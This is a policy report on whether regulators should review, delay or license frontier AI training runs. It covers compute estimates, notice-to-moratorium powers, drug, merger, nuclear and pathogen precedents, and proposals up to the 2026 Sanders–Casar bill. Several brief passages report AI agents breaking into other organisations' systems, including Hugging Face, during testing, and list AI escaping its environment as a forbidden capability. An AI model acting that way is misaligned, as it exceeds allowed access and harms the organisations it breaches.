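# Regulator Review of Frontier AI Training Runs and the Power to Delay Them

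## How frontier models are trained and where a regulator could step in

Regulator review of frontier AI training runs is a proposed form of oversight in which a public authority would examine a developer's plan for a large training run before it begins, and could delay the run, attach conditions to it or refuse it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A training run is the planned computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most current rules for frontier models apply when a company releases one. As of December 2026, no known law requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model, though bills before the US Congress would apply during development.

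What a review could accomplish depends on when in a model's development it happens. The large companies publish little about how they develop their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from an open project by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides much more detail. It documents six language models from the first experiments to the final weights (the finished parameters), along with the data, the code and 380 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Its largest model is well below frontier scale, but the steps come in much the same order.

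### Experiments and design

Before the large run, engineers train many small models with different designs and data, and extrapolate the results to the size they want. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called such experiments essential before a long and expensive pre-training run. The K2 Team used its experiments to fit a rule for setting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) at different model sizes. It chose its mixture of training data by predicting test scores at full size rather than relying on the small models' scores, and the resulting mixture was heavy in web text.

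At this point the large model does not exist. The developer has small models, code, data, access to many chips, and a forecast. Everything about the large model is still open, including its size and architecture, what goes into its training data, which tests will interrupt the run, and how the company will guard the finished model.

By the time the final training run begins, however, a developer has already spent a lot of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runts took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These estimates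 have wide error bars, and they measure dollars rather than operations, which differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. The remaining spending also can't all be attributed to a single later model. Still, a regulator who steps in just before the main run acts before the model is trained but after much of the research is done. If the regulator refused the run, the developer would keep much of what it had learned and could use it in its next plan.

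### Pre-training and the size of a run

Pre-training is the first and most general phase. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A model gets most of its knowledge during pre-training, which also takes most of the compute.

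Developers and lawmakers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate of the total is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from a simple count. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as OpenAI's researchers reckoned in the paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much, another 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the resulting figure of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

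6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, therefore takes N to be only the active parameters, meaning those that work on each token. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, has 379 billion parameters but uses 23.6 billion per token, so its pre-training comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 379 billion in the formula would give an answer sixteen times too high.

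The formula also leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. In the models that the GPT-3 paper covers, attention usually made up less than 10% of the total, but it grows with the length of the context. *Scaling Laws* gives the rule of thumb that attention is negligible while the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) exceeds a twelfth of the context length. K2-Horizon's largest model has a width of 6,144, which is well above that threshold for the 8,192-token passages of its pre-training but far below it for the later passages of about 512,000 tokens.

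We can estimate how long a training run takes and what it costs from its FLOP count and the chips it uses. Suppose an Nvidia H800 chip runs at a quarter of its top speed and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. The example run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 67 million chip-hours and costs about $135 million. It would last about eight weeks on 50,000 of these chips, and less time on the same number of newer ones.

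During those weeks the developer saves checkpoints. Engineers can load and test one, then continue the run, stop it, or go back to an earlier copy. The architecture is fixed for practical purposes, but developers can still change the data, as the K2 Team did when it switched to an updated mixture for the second part of its largest run. If a run halts halfway, roughly half its compute has been used, but training can resume from the saved checkpoint.

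*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that tests on a base model, before any post-training, did not reliably predict how well it did afterwards. The paper's workaround was to give each candidate a short, fixed course of further training and test the result. An inspector testing a raw checkpoint would probably have to do something similar.

### From base model to working system

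Developers now commonly add a stage called mid-training after pre-training. K2-Horizon's largest model was mid-trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including longer documents and records of work by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). By the 6ND formula, that adds about an eighth to the pre-training compute. Mid-training can noticeably improve a model's skills. In *Priming Base Models*, 500 billion tokens of it raised one model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 32.0 to 35.5 when both versions were given the same fine-tuning.

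Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and improves particular skills. It mainly uses fine-tuning on examples of good work and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in an environment such as a search engine or a sealed-off computer, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged them into one model within minutes and finished with more fine-tuning. All of this took 13.3 days.

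Compute for reinforcement learning is calculated differently from compute for pre-training because the model must generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on the result takes 6, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 in total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a pass through a reference copy of the model, which brings the total to 10. At 8 FLOP, the 500-billion-parameter model in the example would have to generate and learn from 15 trillion tokens before its reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training, though a much smaller amount can still change what the model can do.

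By this stage the developer has paid most of the cost of the final run but can still adjust how the model behaves. One base model can yield several versions, some with safeguards and some without. A company can also hold back a reinforcement-learning run on its own, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skill, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports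 that the large run restarted on 28 August. The company made both decisions without a regulator's order, but they show that a pause at this stage is practicable.

### Testing, internal deployment and release

The evaluation organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Outsiders can see less of what happens between the last training step and the public announcement, and the word "deployment" needs to be used carefully when describing that period.

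Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Papers differ on which models this covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems available only within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can also use it. The second definition is broader and fits the reason for concern better, since the danger comes from what the model can access. Staff may use a version without the usual refusals, and it may have access to the company's code or be able to launch training runs.

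Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of this sequence with known dates. Early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities, so the company held a 24-hour alignment review (a check for unintended or harmful behaviour) before it opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that only a limited set of partners would get the model, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff therefore had the model for six weeks before the public had an account of it, and development continued during that period. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI as saying that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to debug the training of Codex releases. Training and internal deployment overlap,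 so a law that treats them as successive steps will misdescribe both.

A model is released when people outside the company get access to it, whether through a paid service, a restricted programme or weights that anyone can download. By then, the developer has spent all the money for training. If it hosts the model as a service, it can still add filters, limit who uses the model or withdraw it. Once others have copied the weights, as they may with K2-Horizon, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

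### Where the state could act

A state could step in at any of four points. Before training, a regulator would have a plan, a forecast and the results of small models. It could ask for changes to almost anything, but it would be judging a model that does not yet exist. At a checkpoint during training, it could test a partial model and then let the run continue, change its course or halt it. Before internal deployment, it would have a working system and could restrict what that system is allowed to access. Before release, it would have more evidence than at any earlier point, but fewer options, mainly limiting access to the model or refusing to allow its release. The question here is whether the state should act before training and at checkpoints, or whether powers over internal deployment and release are enough.

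Acting that early was already under discussion in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) raised the option of licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the paper's co-authors. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on very large training runs, but not to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025).

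The laws that followed mostly took a different approach. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate and reduce their risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, rely on published safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. None of the three requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicines and nuclear power, where regulators can examine the work well before a product reaches anyone, and conclude that AI developers' duties begin mainly at external release. This slightly overstates the contrast, because both state laws also cover extensive internal use, though neither defines "extensively".

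By the autumn of 2026, at least one developer was asking for more than transparency. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) supported mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Such rules would still need to specify when capability is measured. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly answers this for the company itself, since it requires safeguards from the point at which a model reaches the Critical level during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

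## Notice, review, approval and stop orders, and their record in other fields

Proposals for the state to act before training are often all called licensing, but they would give a regulator very different powers. They differ in who has to act, who has the burden of proof, what a developer can do after a refusal, and what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. Under some proposals the run could then go ahead, while under others it would have to wait, leaving tens of thousands of chips idle.

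### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Notification is the weakest of the four powers. The developer tells the regulator about a run, typically its size and starting date, and can proceed without waiting for an answer. Neither side has to prove anything, and the regulator has no request to refuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked this way.

Under a risk assessment requirement, the developer must tell the regulator before starting a run what the model may be able to do and what precautions the developer plans to take. The developer has to show only that the filing is complete and honest. The regulator can return an incomplete filing or penalise a false one, but it can't forbid the run for being too dangerous. If the regulator doesn't reply, the run goes ahead.

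In a review with a standstill period, the developer must wait a fixed time, such as 30 days from filing, during which the regulator may object on specified grounds. If the regulator does not object by the deadline, the developer may begin. The burden therefore starts with the regulator, which must act in time and cite one of the grounds. Much of that burden can shift back to the developer, however, if one ground is that the filing contains too little information to judge the risk. After an objection, the developer must fix the problem or win an appeal before it begins.

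Under a training licence, a developer applies for permission for a particular run and has to satisfy the regulator that the run meets the legal standard. The developer may not begin until the regulator agrees, so silence from the regulator blocks the run rather than allowing it. After a refusal, the developer can revise the plan, apply again or go to court, but it can't train in the meantime.

A developer licence covers the company rather than a single training run. The company must show, when it first applies and at each renewal, that its security, testing and management meet standing conditions. It may not train any covered model without the licence, but once licensed it can start each run without asking, and the run proceeds unless the regulator intervenes. Revoking the licence would halt all of the company's covered training at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it over a fault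 in a single run.

A stop order takes effect after a run has begun, so it doesn't fit neatly on the scale from notice to review to approval, and a law can add it to any of them. The run continues until the regulator acts. The regulator must normally show a ground for the order, such as a breach of conditions or a serious danger, though an emergency power may let it halt the run before proving the danger at a hearing. The developer can resume if the regulator lifts the order.

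A moratorium bars a whole class of runs, either for a fixed time or until officials meet some condition. The legislature or government decides once for the whole class, and officials then consider individual plans only if the law allows exemptions. If the ban has no end date, it stays in force until someone acts to end it, and whoever wants to train has to make the case for doing so.

A government could move from one power to the next over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a duty to notify to grow into a duty to file a safety case, and then perhaps into a requirement that regulators approve particular runs. At that last stage, he would put the burden on the developer, so that a run should not happen unless regulators are satisfied that the risks are low enough. He thinks the extra work would be small, because companies already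 assess risks when they plan something so expensive. He may be right about the paperwork, but developers would also have to wait for an answer, and how much that delays a run depends heavily on which power the law uses.

### One training plan under each power

Suppose a company called Halden plans the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the first section, which takes about eight weeks on 50,000 chips. It sends the regulator its plan on 1 March and wants to start on 15 March. The plan has two faults. Halden will keep its checkpoints on a network that hundreds of contractors can reach, and it won't test for hacking ability until the run is over. In one version, a reviewer spots both faults on 25 March. In the other, nobody reads the plan because the regulator is short of staff.

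| Power | A reviewer spots the faults on 25 March | Nobody reads the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The run is ten days old. The reviewer can ask for changes, and Halden can decline. | The run starts on 15 March. |
| Filed risk assessment | The same, unless Halden hid the faults, in which case it faces a penalty. | The run starts on 15 March. |
| 30-day standstill | The regulator objects. Halden moves its checkpoints, adds a test at the halfway point and starts in April. | The run starts on 31 March with both faults. |
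| Training licence | Halden makes the same repairs and waits for a decision. | The run does not start. |
| Developer licence (which Halden already holds) | The regulator can act only if the faults breach the standing conditions. It may then suspend all of Halden's covered runs. | The run starts on 15 March. |
| Stop order | Halden halts with about 18% of the compute spent and early checkpoints already on the exposed network. | The run ends around 10 May. |
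| Moratorium on runs of this size | The run does not start, and repairing the faults makes no difference. | The run does not start. |

The standstill period and the training licence lead to nearly the same result when the regulator reviews the plan. If nobody reviews it, Halden can start the run anyway once the standstill ends, but under a licence it has to keep waiting for approval. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle would cost $2.4 million a day, although Halden would probably find other work for them. The choice between the two powers is therefore largely about whether a shortage of staff at the regulator should expose the public to an unreviewed run or delay the developer.

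The stop order seems less disruptive, since Halden can resume from a checkpoint, but it comes too late for some faults. If a thief copied an early checkpoint from the exposed network on 20 March, halting the run five days later would not undo the theft.

### Drug trials and the 30-day clock

The best-documented standstill period is the American one for testing new drugs on people. The sponsor, meaning the company or researcher responsible for the trial, files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency agrees, unless it imposes a clinical hold. A hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way, so it serves as both an objection and a stop order.

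The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold only on certain grounds. For a first trial in humans, usually with 20 to 80 people, these include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. For later and larger trials, the agency may also object that the plan's design is clearly deficient for its stated aims. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the agency must first try to settle the problem with the sponsor. It can then impose the hold by telephone and send written reasons within 30 days.

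Once a hold is in place, a trial can no longer proceed just because the FDA has not responded. The FDA has 30 days to answer a sponsor's complete response, but the trial stays on hold if the agency misses that deadline. The regulations also contain a small licensing system for emergency research that enrols patients without their informed consent. A sponsor may not begin such a trial without the FDA's written authorisation, however long it waits. A law on AI training could similarly impose a standstill period on most covered runs and require explicit permission for the few that worry officials most.

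Sponsors disliked the immediate effect of holds from the start. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* describes one commenter's proposal that no hold take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, except where the safety and rights of human subjects were at stake. The agency replied that its reviewers had little time, because a study could begin after 30 days and then change direction. An AI regulator would have the same reason to want a fast stop order if training runs could begin automatically after a set period.

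Holds are fairly common but seldom permanent. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 (8.9%) on hold within the 30-day review period. More than half of those became active within a year, and reviewers most often cited chemistry and manufacturing problems. At the agency's centre for biological products, the share of applications on hold fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024, according to *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Plant-based products fared worse than ordinary drugs. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of applications through 2020 were held or withdrawn at first review.

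Those figures are rates for applications. The drug centre's total number of holds was less steady, rising from 234 in fiscal year 2018 to 380 in 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. Of the 380, 121 were partial. Without knowing how many trials could have been put on hold each year, we can't tell from this rise whether the FDA became stricter.

The length of a typical hold is harder to establish, because companies don't announce all of them. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that biotechnology companies made public between 2020 and 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80% by the end of the study period, after an average of 6.2 months. That average leaves out the holds still in force, so it probably understates the typical wait. A delay of 6.2 months would be more than three times as long as Halden's training run.

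The fall in holds on biological products is the most relevant to a new regulator. Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, attributed it to early meetings with sponsors, revised internal procedures and better staff training. If he is right, the same legal test can lead to a hold on one application in four or on one in twelve, depending on how well the regulator and the sponsor understand each other before the sponsor files. The first developers to file a training plan would have no earlier rulings to learn from, and the officials would also be new to the work, so the early rate of objections could be high even if most plans were sound.

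Congress has also changed what happens in drug law when the regulator does not respond. Before 1938 a company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, recounts how a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug, made with a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people in 1937. The 1938 law required evidence of safety but let the company sell the drug if the FDA did not refuse within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and made explicit approval a condition of sale. Clinical trials can still go ahead if the agency does not object.

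American officials now worry that even the lighter rule is slow. The US health department's *Operation TrialBlazer* cites Australia, where a trial can begin within 70 days of a final protocol, and China, which registered more than 7,100 trials in 2024, or 39% of the world's total. Australia's national regulator receives notice of most trials but does not assess them. It can rely on notice alone because an ethics committee has to approve each trial first. AI developers have no equivalent outside committee, so if they only had to notify a regulator, nobody independent would assess the plan for a training run.

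### Merger filings

American merger law also uses a standstill period but leaves a heavier burden on the government. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and normally wait 30 days. If officials want to look further, they issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have complied. After the wait, the companies may merge unless the government persuades a court to stop them by showing that the merger's effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The government can also sue after a merger has closed.

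In recent years the agencies have issued second requests for roughly 2% of reported deals, so nearly all companies wait only a month. The investigations that follow a second request often take most of a year, and companies sometimes drop or change a deal to avoid a trial.

That sorting would suit a regulator with a small staff, but the court stage would suit it less well. A judge in a merger case has to forecast what a combined company will do, but can draw on prices, market shares and the companies' internal documents. Officials trying to stop a training run would have to prove that a model was dangerous before it existed, using mostly indirect evidence, so a law on this pattern might delay many runs but prevent almost none.

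### Nuclear construction permits

The American nuclear industry developed under a rule that requires a company to get permission twice, once to build a plant and again to operate it. Nearly every US power reactor now running went through both steps, although companies can now apply for a single combined licence instead. At both steps, the applicant has to prove its case, and a lack of response from the regulator never counts as permission.

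The construction permit is the precedent here most like a training licence, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant it before the design is complete. The applicant describes the main design criteria, identifies the safety questions that still need research, and sets out a programme for answering them. The commission must find reasonable assurance that the applicant will settle those questions by the time it completes the plant, and that the plant can run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. A training licence could similarly allow pre-training to start while reserving named questions, such as whether the model can carry out cyberattacks unaided, for a second decision before staff may use the model.

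A company that gets the first permission still risks being refused the second. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction work. The owner obtained the licence that autumn, after further hearings. An AI developer at the same point would already have paid most of the cost of the final run.

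Nuclear permits are also slow. Kairos Power, which is building a small test reactor in Tennessee, filed for its construction permit in September 2021 and received it in December 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. An 18-month wait may be tolerable for a plant that will run for decades, but a frontier model can be out of date by then.

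A reactor designer can calculate how a core will behave from physics that engineers have tested for generations, and the commission can check the calculation. Nobody can yet use a model's architecture and training data to predict its capabilities with similar confidence. The nuclear rule shows that a state can sensibly license something before it exists, but it did so in a field where the science for predicting behavior was mature.

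### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates research on pathogens, is a precedent for a developer licence. Laboratories and their staff must register before they can hold certain dangerous microbes and toxins. In 2023 the program had 226 registered institutions and 8,599 registered people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Each institution must write plans for safety, security and accidents, which the government reviews, and an inspector general can fine violators. The program depends on a published list of agents. An AI regulator would have no such list for the abilities of next year's models, so its standing conditions would probably have to mainly cover matters like security, staffing and testing.

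The same field has the longest experience with pauses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the political dispute is about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. One of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funders of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects that seemed to be covered. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such projects one at a time.

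Nobody outside government can calculate how often that review led to a refusal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the health department did not publish its reviewers' assessments or say how many projects, if any, scientists withdrew after referral. The department argued that confidentiality allowed candid criticism. That is reasonable, but it means that one of the few systems for reviewing experiments by what they might create has left almost no public record of how its reviewers decided.

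A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federally funded work that could be dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules within months. In September the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without new rules. The US Government published them on 20 July 2026 in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Eight days later, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH told scientists that the projects it had already paused would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

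The end of each pause depended on officials finishing the rules that would replace it. The first pause lasted just over three years, and the second had lasted more than fourteen months when the NIH issued its notice. A moratorium on AI training would probably be hard to keep short if it ended only when a new agency published its standards.

The 2026 policy contains the most useful legal test for judging something before it exists. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the research could also do serious harm to society. Research that only "has the potential" to produce such an outcome goes to an independent review body. A project has that potential only if experts see more than a trivial likelihood of the outcome, so one that is technically possible but highly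 unlikely doesn't count. The review body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency then makes the decision, and it releases no money until it has done so.

A scientist whose funded project turns out to be possibly dangerous must halt at once and report it within 24 hours. Otherwise, the institution can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A law on AI training runs could likewise combine a test based on what experts expect beforehand with a duty to stop if a checkpoint shows they were wrong.

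Developers of frontier models nearly always seek greater ability, however, so a ban on training runs that "seek" it would cover almost all of them. The law would have to name the dangerous abilities, and experts would still disagree about borderline plans. They disagreed about an experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the later review framework covered the project, while critics argued that both should have.

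Infectious disease specialists also object that the 2026 policy could weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). AI developers could make a similar complaint if a review held back a model that would help defend computer networks.

This precedent is also limited because it depends largely on government funding. Belfield compares approval of training runs with the approval that regulators require for some high-risk biological experiments, but he makes the American system sound more general than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy mostly does not cover privately funded research, except where the select-agent rules apply. A consulting firm estimated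 in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. The US Government acknowledges in the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous work would require further legislation. Frontier developers pay for their training runs largely with private money, so a condition on research grants would hardly affect them.

### How well the precedents fit a training run

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the drug approval model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends, at least in part, on experiments the developer must run. Officials need the experiments to judge the product, and they need the licence to stop a company from ignoring a bad result. Approval defined this way works best when officials can say what the product is, tests on it predict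 the harm, and one company controls what happens to it.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of this system would fit frontier AI poorly. They argue that the product is hard to define, that nobody can estimate the probabilities of some harms, that risks may spread from one place to another, and that many separate companies are involved in making and using a model. They suggest that regulators learn from lighter forms of oversight while testing methods improve.

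These objections are not equally strong against a review before training. The spread of risk is, if anything, a reason to act before there are weights to copy. The number of companies involved also matters less, because one developer usually plans and runs the training, while thousands of firms may build on the finished model. Defining the product remains awkward, because post-training can turn a licensed base model into several different systems. Unknown probabilities become a bigger problem, because the regulator would have to decide before anyone could test the model.

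*Certified Safe* is more hopeful. It argues that frontier development follows a standard sequence, that only a few models would need approval, and that a regulator could close the gap between what companies know and what the public knows. It takes its procedure mainly from aircraft certification, in which the regulator and the manufacturer agree on requirements and tests before the manufacturer shows that its design passes. The small number of models is an advantage over drug approval. The claim about a standard sequence looks weaker than it did in 2024, because developers now use early versions of a model internally while they are still training it.

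The strongest objection to the FDA comparison is that the agency reviews drugs that already exist. By the time a sponsor applies to start a trial, chemists have made the molecule and the sponsor has usually tested it on animals. Halden's plan would describe a model that nobody had made, supported by results from smaller ones. The FDA's review comes just before the first person takes the drug, and the agency doesn't generally require permission to create the molecule. Its regulations exempt drugs that researchers use only in laboratory tests or on animals, provided that they follow the shipping rules.

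In AI development, the equivalent point is closer to the first internal use of a working model than to the first step of pre-training. Anyone who cites the FDA to support a training licence therefore has to explain why making a model is dangerous when making a new molecule usually isn't. Two possible reasons are that the model could be stolen and that a capable model may act through the tools it uses during training. Both risks vary between runs and grow as training proceeds. The drug precedent therefore better supports review at checkpoints and before internal deployment, while nuclear permits and gain-of-function review better support a decision before the run begins.

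A law based on any of these precedents would have to deal with changes of plan. The FDA may move to terminate an application if the sponsor runs a trial in a substantially different way from the one it described. AI developers can also change a training run midway, as the K2 Team did with its data. If every such change needed fresh approval, the review would continue throughout the run, but if none did, the developer could abandon the plan as soon as the regulator approved it.

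## Proposals that require permission before training

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and members of Congress have proposed that developers be required to get government permission before training a frontier model. Of the six main proposals, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has reached Congress as a bill. It is also the hardest to classify, because published accounts disagree on whether a developer would need approval to train a model or only to release it.

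### Proposals from researchers and campaigners

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing only where an AI activity could do large-scale harm and lighter rules looked inadequate. Their scheme would cover models that might have dangerous capabilities, and they suggested training compute as a simple way to identify them, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example threshold. The basic licence would permit deployment, and a developer would get it by meeting safety standards. They doubted that this would be enough by itself, because someone could steal a model before its release, staff and paid testers use it long before the public does, and a company might never release it, preferring to sell what the model helps it invent.

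They therefore proposed a development licence as a complement. To hold one, a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of risks and incidents, and assesses the risks before each new run. The licence would mostly cover the developer rather than individual runs. Officials would not have to approve each run, so a regulator could stop a particular one mainly by revoking the company's permission to train at all.

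*Certified Safe* proposes that developers of the largest AI projects get a regulator's explicit approval before each large-scale training run and again before deployment, with monitoring after release. The regulator would base each decision on experiments that show the product is safe. That makes sense before deployment, when there is a model to test. Before training, developers can experiment only on smaller models, so the regulator would be approving their preparations more than the product.

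The proposal lists several obstacles, including companies that deploy without approval, the lack of a settled standard for when a model is ready, and unreliable tests. Unreliable tests would matter most when the regulator decides whether to permit training. Refusal at that stage costs the developer least, since it has not yet paid for the run, but the regulator also has the weakest evidence then.

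The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a model bill called the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It would sort AI systems into tiers of concern, at first largely by training compute, and create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to issue permits. Operating a large cluster of AI chips, training a model, holding its weights and deploying it would each require a permit. A developer planning a high-concern model would have to explain how its precautions would prevent major security risks, such as a loss of human control, and could not start training until the agency granted the permit. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, and the agency would have emergency powers to halt work.

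For models of medium concern, the bill has a lighter rule, which is suited to cases where a model's capabilities are hard to predict. The developer can register its plan and begin training without a permit, but it must test the model during training and stop to seek a permit if the model is more capable than expected. The rule depends heavily on the developer testing honestly and often.

ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposed a licensing system in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Anyone planning to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would first need a training licence from a national regulator. The applicant would describe the model and predict its abilities. The regulator would check the plan against a list of forbidden results, including AI that improves AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose abilities nobody can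 bound in advance. The regulator could therefore refuse a run because the developer cannot predict what the model will be able to do.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is a sixth the size of Halden's. At the same efficiency and rental price it would cost about $22 million, so a licence at this level would apply to many companies besides the richest developers. ControlAI would also require a compute licence for large data centres, whose operators would have to know their customers. It would require an application licence for anyone who wants to add major capabilities to a model that already has a training licence. The application licence would cover changes made in post-training, but still more companies would need the regulator's approval.

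Belfield proposes gradually moving developers above a compute threshold from giving notice to needing approval. Starting with notice would let officials learn what an ordinary plan looks like before they have to refuse one, but they could not stop a bad plan in the meantime. Belfield also proposes that an international agency check each state's rules, and that states without a certified system be barred from importing advanced chips. This would make it hard for developers to avoid review by training abroad, as long as the chip-exporting countries kept to the agreement.

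### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

The sponsors also based their case on the companies' promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' Senate office recalled that Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop developing technology they could not operate safely, and that Anthropic had made a similar pledge in 2023. It claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to act on these statements. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused some of its reinforcement learning, but OpenAI itself decided how long to pause and what would count as safe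 enough to resume. Under the bill, a federal department would make those decisions.

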